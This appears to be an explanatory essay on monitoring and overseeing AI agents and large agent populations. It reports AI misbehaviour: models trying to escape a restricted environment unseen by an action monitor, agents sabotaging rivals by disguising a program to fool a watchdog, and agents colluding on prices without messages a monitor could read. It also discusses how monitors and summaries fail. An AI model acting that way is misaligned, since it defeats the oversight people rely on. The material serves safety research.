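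An agent's actions are another visible chain, but they reveal less. AISI tested whether models could escape a simulated restricted environment without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest environment, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off succeeded in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it succeeded in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, as one would expect if more visible steps give a monitor more chances to catch an escape.

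AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents these results as part of a wider decline. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they expected.

The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes a training method that encourages models to keep information about their answers in their chains of thought. This restored much of the monitorability of models whose reasoning had become less informative. It also helped monitors predict the behaviour of ordinary models on three safety benchmarks. But a more informative chain of thought may still omit some of what influenced the answer.

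### Fewer and larger steps

Suppose a job would take a person eight hours, and a model can do three minutes' worth of the thinking between one written step and the next. It has to write at least 160 steps. If it can do 40 minutes' worth, it needs only 12. The calculation is crude because the time estimates are for tasks that models complete about half the time, and some kinds of thinking are much harder to do without writing them down than others. But it shows how a growing network can undo the effect of splitting a task into steps, since the written record gets shorter and leaves out more of the thinking between steps.

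Developers could tell the model to write all 160 steps anyway. That would help someone check the answer, because an argument can be valid even if the model didn't use it. It would help much less with finding out why the model gave that answer. A model that needs only 12 steps may have settled on its conclusion before writing most of the others. To find out, an investigator would have to change some of the steps and see whether the answer changes.

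Using a smaller model is a more dependable way to keep the steps small, because a smaller model needs small steps. But this approach becomes less attractive as the best models improve, if the small model can no longer match them by writing more. It also still leaves 160 steps to check, and the argument may depend on every one.

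## Teams of AI agents: finding faults and keeping watch

A model that can do most of a job without writing anything down still has to write when it works in a team, because the other agents cannot read its internal activity. Dividing a job among agents could therefore bring back some of the readable steps that a more capable model would skip when working alone. But an investigator then has to follow several agents' reasoning as well as the messages between them.

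### One figure in a small team

Suppose four agents write the section on chlorine in the chemical plant report. A planner assigns the work, one worker searches the plant's documents, another drafts the text, and a checker approves it. The site holds 4,200 kilograms of chlorine, but the finished report lists 4,200 tonnes.

| Agent | In the records | Missing from the records |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | An instruction to find the amount of chlorine on site | Whether it thought about units |
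| Search worker | It opened a March inventory and a June delivery log, then sent the figure "4,200" | Why it relied on the inventory |
| Drafting worker | A sentence giving 4,200 tonnes | Whether it considered kilograms |
| Checker | A note reading "figures verified" | What it compared the figure with |

Within a few minutes, an investigator can find where the unit went missing, which would be far harder inside one large network. It is less clear which agent to blame. The report would have been right if the planner had asked for a unit, the search worker had given one, the drafting worker had questioned the number without one, or the checker had reopened the inventory.

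The checker's note is the least useful entry. The checker may have gone back to the inventory, or may only have confirmed that the number in the draft matched the one in the search worker's message. An investigator can tell which only if the system also logs every file an agent opens.

### Reading and questioning a team

Simulations of collective behaviour usually have very simple members, such as cells on a grid that each follow a short rule, which makes them easy to interpret. Language-model agents are far more complicated, but *Conversable Complexity* argues that a team of them can still be readable. The agents' messages, memory files and explanations are in ordinary language, and an observer can ask an agent why it did something. An investigator could ask the search worker why it ignored the delivery log, which isn't possible with a unit in a vision network.

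Observers can also experiment by editing an agent's memory file, running the team again and seeing what changes. This gives stronger evidence than an explanation, because it tests whether the suspected cause made a difference.

*Conversable Complexity* concedes that agents' explanations are the weak part of the case. Models can deceive, flatter or leave things out, so the paper recommends combining an agent's answers with other evidence, such as its behaviour, its internal activity and the files it leaves behind. An agent that no longer has its earlier work in context can only infer its reasons for that work from the log, as the investigator does.

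Files and logs can be misleading too, sometimes because an agent intends them to be. In one experiment, Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. They began to sabotage one another. One agent planned to make its Rust version identify itself as TypeScript so that a rival's watchdog program would leave it alone. Anyone who checked only the program's status would have been fooled, but the agent had written the plan openly in its reasoning.

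Agents can also affect each other without exchanging messages. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they still colluded by matching each other's prices to the penny on a public board. A monitor that read their messages would have caught the collusion in the first case but missed it in the second, because there were no messages to read.

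The record of a message also does not show that any agent used it. Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that placed group orders for several users, and found that making the agents read their messages before ordering fixed more failed orders than running the task again.

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) raise a more speculative worry in *Xeno-Interpretability*. They suggest that models may use distinctions for which people have no concept, and that these could spread between agents while remaining only partly visible in their messages. Their argument is conceptual, and the problem would matter most for teams that work together for a long time.

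The volume of text is a more immediate problem. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that worked through nearly 2,000 sessions without active human intervention. The Fermat run was far larger. According to Martin and colleagues, its 1,000 agents produced a third as many tokens as the earlier project's 6 billion, or about 2 billion. If a token is three quarters of a word, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take about 100,000 hours, or 50 working years.

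### Sorting failures into kinds

Researchers have tried to make such records manageable by classifying the failures in them. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six experts examine runs from seven popular software frameworks for building agent teams. The records averaged over 15,000 lines each. The published version of the paper bases its categories on a close analysis of 150 runs and comes with more than 1,600 labelled runs.

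Their scheme has 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faults in how people specified or designed the system, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking. In one example of misalignment, an agent operating a phone learns the required username format but does not tell the supervising agent, and the login fails.

The chlorine error would fall into all three groups. The planner's instruction was badly specified, the search worker left out information that the drafting worker failed to ask for, and the checker approved a wrong figure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failure because real failures can have several interacting causes. This is sensible, but a label then often describes only one part of the problem, and the investigator still has to work out how the parts combined.

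Other schemes focus on handoffs, when one agent passes work to another. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes one with four categories: missing data, references that change meaning, corrupted signals, and recipients that lack a necessary ability. A "4,200" passed on without context is a clear case of missing data. These categories may be more useful for teams than categories of individual mistakes, because they describe the handoff itself and don't require anyone to decide which agent was at fault.

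Classifying failures could also help developers foresee them. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examined three cases in which differently organised teams estimated probabilities. In a pipeline, later agents gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. A team whose members criticised each other suppressed a correct minority view. The third case did not fit neatly into any one of Cemri and colleagues' categories. According to the paper, predicting a team's typical failure from its design is feasible, but three cases are too few to show how reliable such predictions would be.

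The checker is a good place to start an investigation. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found that verification failures strongly predicted the failure of the whole run. This is plausible, because a working checker would have stopped many of the other mistakes. But somebody first has to notice that a run has failed, and *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for agent teams, found that faulty runs often finish without any error signal. The chlorine report, for example, would look like a success until a reader questioned the figure of 4,200 tonnes.

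### Finding the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark that tests whether a language model can trace a failure to its source. It has 184 records of failed runs from 127 teams. An algorithm generated most of the teams, and their runs have at most 10 steps. The other records come from one hand-built team, Magentic-One, whose five agents handle jobs such as browsing the web and reading files. Its runs have up to 130 steps.

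The benchmark needs one right answer for each record, so Zhang and colleagues define a "decisive error". Let $\Delta_{i,t}$ be 1 if correcting agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$, and having the later steps proceed correctly, would turn the failure into a success. If several mistakes meet this test, the earliest one counts:

$$t^* = \min\{t : \Delta_{i,t} = 1 \text{ for some agent } i\}$$

By this rule, the planner caused the chlorine error, because an instruction that mentioned units would have prevented it. That answer is consistent but partly a convention. A developer who wants to prevent similar errors might do better to fix the checker.

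Three experts found the labelling hard. They spent a total of 84 hours on the 184 records, or about 27 minutes per record, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first answers. They discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed.

The researchers then gave the records to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It read the whole record at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the record contained the mistake. These are its average percentages of correct answers when it was and wasn't given the right answer to the original task.

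| Method | Agent, generated teams | Agent, hand-built team | Step, generated teams | Step, hand-built team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| Whole record at once | 52.7 | 54.3 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| One step at a time | 30.6 | 33.6 | 20.4 | 7.9 |
| Repeated halving | 37.1 | 44.0 | 20.3 | 6.9 |

Reading the whole record at once was the best way to identify the agent but the worst way to identify the step. A combined method, in which the model first read everything to choose an agent and then went through that agent's steps one by one, raised accuracy on the step to 12.3% for the hand-built team. It used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the record once.

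Accuracy fell as records got longer. Zhang and colleagues sorted the hand-built team's runs into five groups by length, and in the longest group, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods identified the faulty step almost 0% of the time. The team was the same throughout, so the number of agents doesn't explain the decline. Some decline was inevitable, because a random guess among 100 steps is right a tenth as often as one among 10. The longer records may also have come from harder tasks.

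An answer that is close to the right step can still save an investigator time. When the model read the whole record, its answer was within five steps of the right one in 43% of the hand-built team's runs. That would narrow a search from 100 steps to 11, although the investigator would not know which answers to trust. The methods were also better at finding patterns across many runs. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as most often responsible. This helps a developer decide what to improve but does not explain any particular failure.

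GPT-4o is far behind current models, so a good AI investigator would probably score higher now. The reasoning models that Zhang and colleagues tried, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, did not consistently beat GPT-4o, but they are old too.

Newer methods also give the investigating model more help. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes A2P, which prompts the model to reason about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Another method, AgenTracer, trains a small model on runs that researchers replayed with changes or deliberately sabotaged. Most such methods use the record of events but not information about which agents can communicate with which. This seems to be a serious drawback, since an agent cannot have caused an error in work that its output could not reach.

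When researchers sabotage a run, they know exactly where the error is. But each planted error has one known source, so a model trained on these runs may learn to look for a single cause even when a failure has several. Better models will not remove the ambiguity about what caused a failure. *MAESTRO* gave three additional AI judges the same final answers, along with the correct ones, and the judges sometimes disagreed about the cause.

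### How a team's arrangement spreads errors

The number of places an error could have come from depends on which agents communicate with each other. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents work alone and a final step joins their answers without checking them. In centralised teams, a lead agent assigns and reviews the work. In decentralised teams, all the agents debate with each other. Hybrid teams have a lead, but the workers can also talk to each other directly.

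The researchers tested 260 combinations of team, model and task, using nine models and six sets of tasks, such as financial analysis and software repair. Teams and single agents had the same average budget of 4,800 tokens. A turn is one round in which an agent reasons and responds.

| | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
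| Average turns | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Error amplification in the record | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Coordination failures | None possible | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 12.4% |

Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, a ratio of about 1.2, so the figure of 17.2 does not mean that teams were 17 times as likely to fail. Kim and colleagues estimated it from the tokens in each record, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. Yet by their own count, independent teams had no coordination failures, so it is unclear what the figure represents. This measure also had no significant effect on success once they took other measures into account.

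Errors add up across agents much as they do across the steps of a long argument. If each of $n$ agents does a different part of a job and independently makes an error with probability $p$, and any error spoils the result, the team is at most $n$ times as likely to fail as one agent doing one part. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves this bound and sets it beside Kim and colleagues' figures. But Kim and colleagues' main experiments used at most four agents, so the factor of 17.2 cannot be a ratio of this kind.

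If a lead agent catches a share $d$ of the errors, each worker's chance of spoiling the result falls from $p$ to $p(1-d)$. With four agents and a 5% chance of error each, the team fails 18.5% of the time without a lead. With a lead that catches three in four errors, it fails 4.9% of the time, about as often as a single agent fails at its own part. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) notes that adding workers does not provide the same protection, because agents working on different parts of a job are not backups for each other.

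A lead can also spread errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tracked how errors spread through teams over time and found that they quickly reached nearly everyone in teams with a hub or very dense connections, but accumulated more slowly in decentralised ones. The two findings are compatible because a lead stops the errors it recognises and passes the ones it accepts to everybody. An investigator who finds the same mistake in many workers' output should therefore check the lead first.

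#### Performing well and being easy to follow

Independent teams did worst, but their errors are probably the easiest to trace, because no agent could pick up a mistake from another. Hybrid teams completed almost as many tasks as centralised ones, but their records had 60% more turns and their rate of coordination failures was about seven times as high. An investigator would therefore have good reason to prefer the centralised design, even though a developer who looked only at success rates would see little difference between the two.

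Kim and colleagues ran two Google models in teams of up to nine agents and found that adding agents stopped improving performance while teams were still fairly small. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer agents in decentralised teams and gained little beyond five in centralised ones.

The task mattered more than the team's size. Centralised teams did 81% better than single agents at financial analysis, where agents can study news, company filings and operations separately. Independent teams did 70% worse than single agents at planning in the game Minecraft. In one example, a team had one agent look up a recipe, a second check the inventory and a third make the item, although only the third agent's work was necessary.

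Kim and colleagues also suggest that teams rarely help when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Most results on two sets of tasks they examined separately fit this pattern, but the statistical term for it was no longer significant once they accounted for having only six sets of tasks.

These limits depend on the models and the budget. Four agents sharing 4,800 tokens have little left for thinking, whereas the Fermat team had about 2 million tokens per agent. Coordination has also improved. When Anthropic increased teams building a computer game from 10 agents to 80, the share of proposed changes accepted into the game fell steeply for two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping each agent to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 got most of its changes accepted while its agents also shared files.

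Faults may be easiest to trace among the agents that kept to their own files, because a bug in a file with one author can be attributed to that agent. If ten agents wrote the file, someone has to work out who wrote each line. Better teamwork could therefore make it harder to tell which agent is responsible for a fault.

### How many agents one person can oversee

Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the average number of turns in teams of different sizes:

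$$T = 2.72\,(n+0.5)^{1.724}$$

For 10 agents, the curve predicts about 157 turns, 22 times as many as a single agent took. This prediction extrapolates beyond the team sizes used to fit the curve, and the number of turns also depends heavily on how the agents are arranged. Three independent agents averaged 11.4 turns, while three decentralised ones averaged 26.1. But if the curve is even roughly right for larger teams, the record grows considerably faster than the team, and so does the work of reading it.

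People who control several robots face a similar problem. Michael Lewis (2013) reviewed research on it and distinguished tasks by how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots, $n$. Effort stays constant if one command serves the whole group, grows in proportion to $n$ if each robot needs separate attention, and grows faster than $n$ if the robots depend on one another. All three can occur in the same team of AI agents. An overseer can set one goal for the whole team, but must read each agent's draft separately and may have to compare drafts that depend on each other.

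For independent robots, researchers estimate the number that one person can handle, called the fan-out, from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator must spend with it before it can continue. Then

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

If each agent works alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, one person can oversee 10 agents, attending to one while the other nine work. This calculation assumes that the agents need attention at evenly spaced times and that the overseer switches between them instantly, so the practical limit is lower.

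Dependence between agents lowers the limit further. Suppose the overseer must also spend 15 seconds checking each agent's work against every other agent's. With $n$ agents, each interaction then takes $1 + 0.25(n-1)$ minutes. With five agents, that is 2 minutes, which allows a fan-out of 5.5, so the overseer can manage all five. With six, it is 2.25 minutes, which allows a fan-out of only 5, so the limit falls from 10 agents to 5.

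As models learn to work alone for longer, the fan-out rises only if the overseer can review their work more quickly or is willing to review less of it. An agent that has worked all day leaves more to review than one that has worked for an hour. If every hour of work takes 6 minutes to review, the fan-out is 11 whether the overseer checks in hourly or every ten hours.

People had to review very little in Anthropic's Fermat projects. Martin and colleagues write that a researcher directed the first project's dozens of agents, but the direction was light. According to Anthropic's technical report on that run, people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, and wrote no mathematics beyond a one-line statement of the theorem. No researcher steered the 1,000-agent team, although its software sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time remaining. At one minute per agent, a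 human overseer would have needed almost 17 hours to check every agent once, in a run that lasted less than 29 hours.

This worked because a computer could check every proof, so nobody had to read the agents' messages to each other. With a chemical plant report, someone would have to decide whether the agents had used the right documents.

Good records can reduce the work too. In the first project's early attempts, agents lost track of what they had done and stopped collaborating effectively. Anthropic then moved them to a platform with a shared map that linked each statement to the smaller ones needed to prove it. According to Anthropic's account of the project, the platform also kept a plain-language description of every statement. The platform was meant to help agents find and reuse each other's work, but a map like this would also let a person start from a doubtful result and read only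 the statements it depends on.

### Adding AI monitors and summaries

AI systems can read records much faster than people. In the 1,000-agent run, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and a second monitor later reviewed all the team's actions. Martin and colleagues used both and also restricted the agents' environments, because they did not think any single safeguard would be enough.

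With monitors, the overseer judges alarms instead of reading records, but the number of alarms still grows with the team. Suppose each of 1,000 agents takes 500 actions, and a monitor flags one harmless action in 1,000. A person spending 5 minutes on each of the 500 false alarms would need about 42 hours, longer than the whole Fermat run. A second monitor that dismissed 90% of the false alarms would cut this to about 4 hours, but developers would also have to measure how many true alarms it dismissed.

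Whether a monitor catches a fault also depends on how much of the team it examines at once. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, a monitor that read each seller's behaviour separately could easily have missed the collusion, which shows up only when the prices are compared. In the chlorine example, a monitor that read each message separately might have approved the search worker's, since "4,200" matches the inventory.

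Like the critics in Drexler's proposal, monitors that run on the same model may share its blind spots. If the workers use that model too, the monitors may miss the errors that the workers are most likely to make. Anthropic found that similar agents often make the same choices. In one early run, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name.

Summaries save even more time, but they can leave out a crucial fact. Another of Anthropic's experiments shows how this could happen without dishonesty. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had its own information pointing to the right one. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups running on Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, and groups running on other models 17% to 36%.

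Facts known to only one agent evidently tend to drop out of the discussion or fail to persuade the others. Even an accurate summary of the discussion could then omit them. To catch such omissions, the summarising model needs access to what each agent found, including the files it opened, and the overseer should sometimes compare the summary with randomly chosen parts of the record.

Developers can test a summariser or monitor more directly by planting errors in old records, such as removing a unit from a figure, and counting how many it reports. If it reports all of 50 planted errors, they can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 6% of errors of that kind. They should include errors that arise only from a combination of agents. The test records should also be as long as those it will read in use, because Zhang and colleagues' methods did much worse on long records.

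## When large populations become easier to predict

An overseer responsible for thousands of agents could also try to forecast what the whole population will do instead of following individual agents. Such forecasts can become more accurate as the population grows.

The mathematician Warren Weaver (1948), in *Science and Complexity*, used billiard balls to explain why large populations can be easier to predict. Calculating the path of one ball is a problem of simplicity, with only a few variables. Two or three balls are surprisingly harder, and tracking ten or fifteen takes so much labour that it is impracticable. With millions of balls on a huge table, the problem gets easier again. Nobody can trace a particular ball, but statistics can give the average number that hit a stretch of rail each second. Weaver called this disorganised complexity.

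Whether the difficulty falls depends on what we are predicting. It is easy to predict how many balls will hit the rail in the next minute when there is one ball, hard when there are fifteen and easy again when there are millions, but adding balls never makes it easier to predict where a particular ball will be.

Having many components doesn't guarantee that statistics can predict a system. If someone lines up many billiard balls and rolls them along parallel paths, they never collide, and statistics based on random collisions give the wrong answers. Weaver used the term "organised complexity" for problems in which many factors depend on each other in a structured way, such as what determines the price of wheat. He thought that averages could not solve these problems, however many factors there were.

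### Why averages settle down

Suppose each of $n$ agents makes an error with probability $p$, and any two agents' errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The share of agents that make an error then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

If the errors are independent, $\rho$ is zero and the spread approaches zero as $n$ grows. Otherwise it never falls below $\sqrt{\rho\,p(1-p)}$. These are the figures for an error rate of 20%, in percentage points.

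| Agents | Spread if errors are independent | Spread if the correlation is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 4.0 |

A correlation of 0.01 between agents is too small to notice by comparing two of them, yet it removes nearly all the benefit of going from 10,000 agents to a million. Copies of one model that all read the same misleading document could easily be more strongly correlated.

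Averaging can still work when agents influence each other strongly, as long as the influence is regular. If agents meet at random, they all face roughly the same mix of partners, so an observer can make a mean-field prediction, which replaces the separate encounters with their average effect.

### Agents that settle on a word

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) tested such predictions on the naming game. Agents meet in random pairs, and each chooses one of two words. Both gain 100 points if their words match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent remembers only its last five meetings, and its instructions don't mention a wider population. Even so, the whole population usually ends up using the same word.

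Every agent in a population was a copy of the same model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 or Qwen's QwQ-32B. The researchers used eleven pairs of words that tend to reveal bias, such as "man" and "woman". An agent that chooses between two words and remembers five meetings can be in any of 1,365 memory states, including those in which its memory is not yet full. The researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word in each state. They then simulated agents that drew their words from these probabilities. This gave nearly the same results as running the models and made large populations practical to simulate.

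If $x_k$ is the share of agents in memory state $k$, and $\dot{x}_k$ is the rate at which that share changes, the mean-field equation is

$$\dot{x}_k = \sum_{i,j} P_k(i,j)\,x_i x_j - x_k$$

where $P_k(i,j)$ is the chance that an agent in state $i$ ends up in state $k$ after meeting one in state $j$. The sum adds agents whose meeting leaves them in state $k$, and the last term removes those that have another meeting. Multiplying $x_i$ by $x_j$ assumes that an agent's own state reveals nothing about whom it will meet.

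The number of agents does not appear in the equation, and an observer has 1,365 of these equations to solve whether there are ten thousand agents or ten million.

#### A smaller version of the game

A made-up game with simpler rules shows how population size affects the result. Agents change their word only after a mismatch. Users of word A then switch 50% of the time, and users of word B switch 40% of the time. Each agent has a 60% chance of starting with A.

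In a mismatch, A loses a user if its user switches and B's does not, which has a probability of $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$. It gains one with a probability of $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$. If $x$ is the share of agents using A, about $2x(1-x)$ of all meetings are mismatches. In a round with as many meetings as agents, the share therefore changes by about

$$-0.2\,x(1-x)$$

This is negative unless everyone uses the same word, so a very large population always ends up with B. In a small group, A can win by luck. Its chance in a group of $N$ agents is

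$$\frac{1.3^N-1}{1.5^N-1}$$

where 1.5 is the ratio of 0.3 to 0.2, and 1.3 is $0.4 + 0.6 \times 1.5$, which reflects the agents' first choices.

| Agents | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 6 | 37% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 24 | 3% |
| 50 | 0.1% |

Someone trying to predict which word wins would be right 60% of the time with one agent, 50% with three, and 97% with 24. In large groups, the winner is the word that each agent was less likely to choose at first.

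#### What the language models did

Flint and colleagues found that larger populations were more consistent for every model and word pair. Above some threshold size, every run that reached consensus settled on the same word. The threshold was two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White".

In one GPT case, single agents had no real preference between "White" and "African", but the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 0.626 to 0.720, 0.981 and 1.00 across four increasing population sizes. In small populations, a word that gained an early lead by chance usually spread to everyone, but in large ones chance rarely produced a lead big enough to overcome the agents' drift towards "African".

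Populations could also go against individual agents' preferences. A single Llama agent favoured "straight" over "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". A safety test of one agent, or even five, would have suggested the wrong forecast. All four models had similar first preferences between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her", while GPT and Llama populations settled on "his".

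To forecast the outcome, an observer therefore has to know how agents react to successes and failures, not just what they prefer. The observer can measure these reactions in a single agent, but that takes many more questions than asking about its preferences.

Large Llama populations reached no consensus on two word pairs, "old"/"young" and "less"/"more". The equations account for this too. For "less"/"more", universal agreement on either word is unstable, so a few agents who use the other word can break it up. An observer can predict that the population will stay mixed without being able to predict which word a given agent will use next.

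These forecasts are weaker than the cutoff theorems, which cover every possible run. If one word won all of 1,000 simulated runs, the other could still have up to about a 0.3% chance of winning the next run.

### Groups that can settle either way

Even a very large group may have more than one stable outcome. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied agents that see everyone else's current opinion and then choose between two positions. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. In almost every case, the chance that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed

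$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl\{1+\tanh[\beta(m+h)]\bigr\}$$

Here $m$ runs from −1, when everyone holds the second opinion, to 1, when everyone holds the first. The strength of conformity is $\beta$, and $h$ is the model's own bias towards the first opinion. The function $\tanh$ is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. A large group stops changing when

$$m = \tanh[\beta(m+h)]$$

When $\beta$ is 2 and $h$ is 0.1, a slight bias towards the first opinion, the equation has two stable solutions. If more than about 40% of the group hold the first opinion at the start, support for it rises to about 99%. If fewer do, it falls to between 3% and 4%. Adding agents makes this rule more reliable, because chance matters less, but a forecaster still has to know how the group was split at the start.

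A strong enough bias removes the second outcome. The limit is

$$|h| = \sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}} - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\text{artanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}}$$

which is about 0.27 when $\beta$ is 2.

The experiments with groups of 50 agents were consistent with this. Agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B always moved from an even split towards "gender self-identification" and away from "biological sex classification". When 90% of them started with "biological sex classification", nearly every group stayed there. Between renewable energy and fossil fuels, agents running on the same model always ended up favouring renewable energy. More than 60% of the opinion pairs had two stable outcomes for Gemma, compared with about 30% for the ChatGPT model.

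A group can hold an opinion because of agents that are no longer in it. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their minds to a group of 50, then removed them. The group kept its new opinion, even though its members had no memory. An investigator who examined only the remaining agents could see that each was following the majority, but not how that majority had formed.

#### The effect of group size on conformity

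The researchers also measured the response curve in groups of 20 to 500 agents, using three models and three pairs of opinions, and found that it kept its shape. Conformity stayed about the same or increased slightly as the groups grew, while the agents' own bias tended to weaken. These measurements tested how one agent responds to a larger group, and the researchers did not repeat all their experiments on final outcomes at each size. If the pattern holds, larger groups are less subject to chance but more likely to have two stable outcomes, so a forecaster would need to know more about their history.

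Older models behaved differently. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave agents a choice between two arbitrary options and found that most models followed the majority less closely as the group grew. To reach full agreement in a reasonable time, a group needs a $\beta$ above roughly

$$\frac{\ln N}{2}$$

which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Agreement became practically impossible beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The two studies used different models and different kinds of choice, so it is unclear which of these explains the contrast.

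A group that never fully agrees may still be predictable. With no bias and a $\beta$ of 1.5, a large group settles with about 93% of agents on one side. If the group starts evenly split, however, chance early on determines which side gets the majority, and adding more agents doesn't make that side easier to predict.

### Who each agent can see

In the populations described so far, every agent could meet or see every other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed agents from the naming game on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, where each met only its own fixed set of contacts.

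Changing the network of connections usually did not change which word won. In 42 combinations of model and word pair, every run reached consensus on every network, and in 40 of those the same word won most runs on every network. The choice between "she" and "he" in GPT populations was one of the two exceptions.

| Agents | Runs won by "she" when everyone can meet | Runs won by "he" with four contacts each |
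|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

In both cases, one outcome became more certain as the population grew, but that outcome differed between the cases. A forecaster who wrongly assumed that all the agents could meet would be more confident about larger populations, and also wrong more often.

Limiting which agents could meet could also produce agreement. Llama populations never agreed on "old" or "young" when everyone could meet, but always did when each agent kept the same four contacts. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the contacts before every meeting, the agreement disappeared. Agents that keep the same contacts come to resemble them, so an agent's state gives some information about the states of the agents it will meet. The simple mean-field equation leaves this out.

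Forecasting the result also requires knowing where agents are in the network, not just how many there are. The researchers measured how many committed agents, which always use the rival word, were needed to overturn an established word. In a network of 10,000 where a few agents had far more contacts than the rest, the median was about 3% of the population if the committed agents were the best connected, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they were the least connected.

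#### Two out of ten and twenty out of a hundred

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) examined how posts spread through networks of 1,000 agents. A few agents shared a post at the start. Whenever more of an agent's contacts shared it, the agent was told how many of its contacts had shared it and how many contacts it had in total, then decided whether to share it too. All the agents ran on one small model, Mistral 7B, and the researchers used four political posts.

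An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post shared it with a probability of at most 0.01. An agent that saw 20 of its 100 contacts share it did so with a probability between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. The proportion is 20% in both cases, so a forecast based only on the proportion would be the same for both agents.

This mistake can be very large when some agents have many more contacts than others. In one type of network, most agents had three to five contacts but some had more than a hundred. Baumann and Starnini averaged the responses for every number of contacts that occurred. Only 11% of agents had ten or more contacts, but their responses made up 94% of the average. Because a smaller proportion of sharers can persuade well-connected agents, the average suggested that almost any post would spread everywhere even if very few agents shared it at first. With the responses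 measured separately, between 4% and 13% of agents had to share a post at the start for it to spread widely.

The averaged forecast was sometimes too low instead of too high, so no single correction would fix both errors. An agent with three contacts, one of whom had shared a post supporting gun ownership, shared it 82% of the time, while the average sharing rate when a third of contacts had shared was 45%. In a sparse network, where many agents have so few contacts, the averaged forecast failed to predict a cascade that spread from 1.6% of agents to about 73%.

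Forecasts worked much better when the researchers measured the response in context. They asked the model 200 times for each combination of $m$ sharing contacts out of $k$, which gave a probability $f(m,k)$. An agent gets another chance to share each time $m$ rises, so the probability that it has shared by the time $m$ contacts have done so is

$$1-\prod_{m'=1}^{m}\bigl(1-f(m',k)\bigr)$$

For example, if a person's chances of sharing a post after the first, second and third contacts share it are 1%, 5% and 20%, the total chance is about 25%. The researchers put these totals into a mean-field theory for networks, which closely predicted how far posts spread and how many initial sharers they needed, although two posts spread slightly earlier than expected.

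Baumann and Starnini point out that this success is unsurprising, because their agents have no memory and see only the post and two numbers. The measurement therefore covers everything that could affect a decision. The failure of the averaged forecasts is more informative because it shows how wrong a forecast can be when the measurement omits just one of those things.

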